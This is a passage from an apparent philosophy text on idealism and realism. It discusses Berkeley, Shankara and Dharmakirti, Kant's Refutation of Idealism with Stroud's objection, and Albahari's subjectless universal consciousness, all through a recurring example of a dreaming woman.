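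When Hylas asks how the visions of a dream differ from real things, Philonous says that dreams are dim, irregular and confused, and that even a lively one would not connect with what came before and after it in the dreamer's life. He adds that whatever method Hylas uses to tell things from illusions will work equally well for Philonous, because it must rely on some difference that people perceive. This seems right, since an idealist can use any test of coherence that compares some experiences with others.

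The test of will causes Berkeley more trouble. The thirsty woman did not choose to see a well, and she could not have wished it away. Berkeley argues that since she does not produce her waking ideas by willing them, another spirit must produce them. By the same reasoning, another spirit produces her dreams, as Ramanuja believed. If Berkeley replies that her own mind makes the well without willing it, then the fact that she doesn't choose what she sees while awake no longer shows that another spirit produces it. The reply also conflicts with Philonous's statement that he has no notion of any action apart from willing.

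Berkeley's best reply is to rely on order alone. Her mind might make up a well for ten minutes, but it could hardly make up a world that obeys the same laws for years, including laws she has never learned. This is a reasonable argument for a cause outside her, though that cause need not be a spirit.

### What exists while everyone sleeps

Suppose the woman's sister also falls into dreamless sleep, and at two o'clock nobody is awake to see the candle, which should be three inches tall by then. If things exist only while someone perceives them, there seems to be no candle at two.

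In sections 45 to 48, Berkeley considers the objection that the furniture would vanish every time he shut his eyes. He first replies that his opponents believe things just as strange. Philosophers generally agreed that colours are sensations and last only as long as someone has them, and medieval theologians taught that God keeps the world in being by continually creating it. Berkeley then explains that when he says bodies cannot exist outside the mind, he means all minds, and "there may be some other spirit that perceives them though we do not."

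So the candle can be three inches tall at two o'clock because God perceives it. This makes Berkeley's position much stronger than that of Prakashananda, who had no God to keep the candle burning. When the woman wakes at three and finds two inches of wax, Berkeley can explain it as well as a realist can, so the example can't be used to choose between matter and a God who never sleeps.

Berkeley says only that there "may be" another spirit, but in the *Three Dialogues* Philonous argues that there must be one. He finds by experience that things are independent of his mind, so they must exist in some other mind when he isn't perceiving them. The same is true of every other finite mind, so there is an eternal mind that perceives everything.

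"Independent" is ambiguous here. Experience shows the woman that she cannot make the candle taller by wishing. It doesn't directly show her that the candle existed at two o'clock. If we grant that it did, perhaps because of the clock and the melted wax, we have this argument:

1. Nothing like a candle can exist unless some mind perceives it.
2. The candle existed at two o'clock.
3. No human being or animal perceived it then.
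4. So some other mind did.

The conclusion follows, but a realist who accepts steps 2 and 3 will take them as a reason to reject step 1. The argument therefore depends on Berkeley's other arguments for step 1, and the one about the tree doesn't establish it.

Berkeley sometimes explains unperceived things without mentioning God. In section 58 he says that nobody perceives the earth moving, but astronomers have good reason to think that anyone suitably placed would see it move among the planets. Similarly, the candle's existence at two o'clock could consist in the fact that anyone who had woken up then would have seen three inches of wax. But then something ought to explain why they would have seen three inches and not four. Philonous rejects a similar proposal from Hylas, that a thing exists if it is perceivable, because he thinks an idea can't exist unless someone actually perceives it.

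An objection about clocks is harder to answer. If God produces every idea directly, the wheels inside the woman's clock do nothing, and God could move the hands of an empty case. Yet when a clock stops, the repairer always finds something wrong inside. Berkeley replies that God chooses to act by regular laws, under which moving hands go with working wheels. This reply is consistent, but it means the wheels are there only to keep the pattern regular, whereas a realist can say that they turn the hands.

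Berkeley answers that nobody can explain how matter produces an idea in a mind, so the realist's explanation lacks its crucial step. He was right that materialists of his day could not explain this, but a realist can still explain how the clock's wheels move its hands without knowing how the clock causes an experience.

### Blue and the awareness of blue

More than a thousand years before Berkeley, the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakirti argued that blue and the awareness of blue are not two things, because people never find one without the other. In his example, someone with defective eyes sees two moons, and the second never appears without the first because there is really only one.

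Shankara sets out an argument of this kind, without naming its author, before replying to it under Brahma Sutra 2.2.28. In Thibaut's translation, *Brahma Sutras (Shankaracharya)*, the Buddhist reasons that if an object and the awareness of it were really distinct, nothing would prevent people from being conscious of one without the other. Since people never are, the Buddhist concludes that the two are identical.

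The premise is close to the definition that realists and idealists share. Of course nobody is aware of blue without an awareness of blue. The other half, that nobody has the awareness without the blue, is also true if "blue" means what appears in that awareness. But if "blue" means the colour of a cloth in a closed drawer, accepting the premise means assuming that there is no such colour, which is the point in dispute. Two things that are always found together can also be different. Nobody has ever seen a shape without a size, but shape and size are different, since two circles can have the same shape but different sizes.

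Shankara replies that the constant connection between a thing and the idea, or awareness, of it has another explanation. In Thibaut's translation, the connection proves "only that the thing constitutes the means of the idea". In the Sanskrit, Shankara says that the two are related as means and end, so the awareness could also be the means by which people reach the thing. Either reading explains why the two always occur together without making them identical. Similarly, a person who can see distant ships only through a telescope never sees them without it, but the ships are not part of the telescope.

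He also tries to show directly that consciousness and its object are distinct. When someone looks at a pot and then at a piece of cloth, consciousness is the same in both cases and only the object changes. When someone sees a jar and later remembers it, the seeing and the remembering differ but the jar is the same. If one thing stays the same while another changes, they cannot be identical. A Buddhist would not accept these examples, because he holds that each moment of consciousness is new and that no jar lasts from the seeing to the remembering.

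Shankara is more persuasive when he appeals to what perception is like. Someone who looks at a post is conscious of the post, not only of a perception. The Buddhists say that an inner object appears "like something external", and Shankara asks how they could say so if nothing external were possible. Nobody, he argues, says that a man looks like the son of a woman who never had children. The comparison is witty but not quite fair, because a drawing can look like a staircase that climbs for ever in a circle, though no such staircase could exist.

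He adds that people should judge what is possible by what perception and the other means of knowledge reveal, and should not dismiss what they perceive because of a puzzle about atoms. This gives them a reason to keep believing in the post, much as Kumarila's trust in uncontradicted cognition does. It doesn't prove that the post would exist without any consciousness at all. Shankara did not think it would, since he held that everything depended on Brahman.

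### Kant's reversal

Immanuel Kant tried to turn the idealists' argument against them. In the "Refutation of Idealism", which he added to the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* in 1787, he argues that people could not be aware of their own minds in the ordinary way unless things existed outside them.

Kant starts from a premise Descartes never doubted, that a person is aware of her own experiences in a certain order. The woman knows that she was thirsty, then dreamed of a well, then woke. To place these events in time, Kant says, she must perceive something that lasts while they come and go. She cannot find it among her own thoughts and sensations, because they come and go too, so it must be something outside her, in space. She can order her night by the clock and the candle, but not by her feelings alone, because then she would have nothing to compare them with.

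Kant accepts that people sometimes experience outer things that are not there, as in dreams and delusions, but he argues that this is possible only because the imagination reproduces what they have perceived before. In his view, the woman can dream of a well that doesn't exist, but she could not have dreamed all her life. The Nyaya philosophers and Kumarila had explained dreams in a similar way, but Kant uses the explanation to argue that inner life as a whole depends on outer perception.

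Advaitins would object that the witness lasts within her. Kant could answer that the witness can't help her tell what came first, because it has no features, nobody perceives it as an object, and it was equally present to the thirst, the well and the waking.

Barry Stroud made the best-known objection to arguments of this kind in a 1968 article, "Transcendental Arguments". Suppose Kant is right that the woman can order her experiences only by thinking of them alongside things that last. A sceptic can reply that she only has to *believe* such things exist, or that they only have to seem to her to exist. To show that they do exist, Kant would need a further principle, such as that a claim has no meaning unless people can find out whether it is true. But anyone who had that principle could use it against the sceptic directly and wouldn't need Kant's argument.

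The dream supports Stroud, because the woman could tell that she had reached the well before she drank, even though the lasting thing she relied on, the well, did not exist. Kant can say that she based the dreamed well on real ones. Vasubandhu would say that earlier cognitions of wells were enough.

Kant's argument would not establish full realism even if it worked. He held that things in space are appearances, and on Neuber's reading of him, appearances depend on the mind while things in themselves do not. So the candle can be outside the woman and outlast any of her thoughts, yet still belong to a world whose spatial and temporal form comes from minds like hers.

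### Consciousness that belongs to nobody

The philosopher Miri Albahari defends an idealism in which the world depends on consciousness but not on anyone's mind. *Perennial Idealism* (Albahari, 2019) offers this view as a solution to the mind-body problem.

Materialists struggle to explain why anything physical should come with experience, and dualists struggle to explain how a separate mind could move a body. Some philosophers have therefore turned to panpsychism, the view that even the smallest physical things have some experience. They have to explain how countless tiny experiences could combine into one woman's thirst. Others start with a single conscious cosmos and have to explain how it divides into many minds. Vaidya splits this "decombination problem" into two questions: how separate minds could exist within one cosmic mind at all, and what would distinguish them from one another.

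The woman's night illustrates the first question. She is thirsty and her sister is comfortable, but neither knows how the other feels. A cosmic subject that had both experiences would know about both, so it is hard to see how its point of view could include the woman's ignorance of her sister.

Albahari's remedy is to give up the assumption that consciousness, at least the most basic kind, must belong to a subject. The other parties to the debate mostly take this assumption for granted. If universal consciousness has no point of view, there is no cosmic point of view that has to contain the sisters' smaller ones.

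Albahari openly draws the main tenets from Advaita sources, including Shankara and the modern teacher Nisargadatta Maharaj, and follows the writer Aldous Huxley in calling them the "Perennial Philosophy". According to the first tenet, everything that appears as concrete reality, from atoms and stars to cats and human beings, is grounded in a consciousness beyond space, time and the division between subject and object. In *Is Universal Consciousness Fit for Ground?*, Albahari describes the system as an account of how the world could be arranged if this were true.

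Mystics' reports are one reason to think that it is true. Many mystics say they have experienced consciousness without a point of view, and some say they live in it permanently. Kumarila's objection to relying on yogis applies here, since mystics of different schools interpret their experiences differently. Even if we accept the reports, they describe what it is like to lose the sense of being a separate self, and a person could lose that sense and still be the one having the experience. Nothing in such an experience would show that pebbles and stars are grounded in it.

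The other reason is that the view avoids its rivals' problems, but it has its own version of the decombination problem. If one consciousness underlies both sisters, something must explain why there are two points of view and why the thirst occurs in one of them. Vaidya suggests, as a reading of Albahari, that individual selves are less real than pure consciousness, and that the problem is hard only for people who treat the two as equally real.

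That helps with the first of Vaidya's questions, because a less real self doesn't take the place of universal consciousness. It does little for the second, because there are still two sisters, however low they rank, and pure consciousness is supposed to have no divisions. On the interpretation of Shankara that Vaidya reports, pure consciousness is also supposed to have no qualities except bliss, so it would be a strange source of thirst. Vaidya thinks that bliss might give rise to other feelings but doesn't explain how.

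An Advaitin can say that the separation between the sisters is an illusion, but an illusion has to appear to someone. Universal consciousness has no point of view from which to be deceived. If the illusion appears to the sisters, each already has her own point of view.
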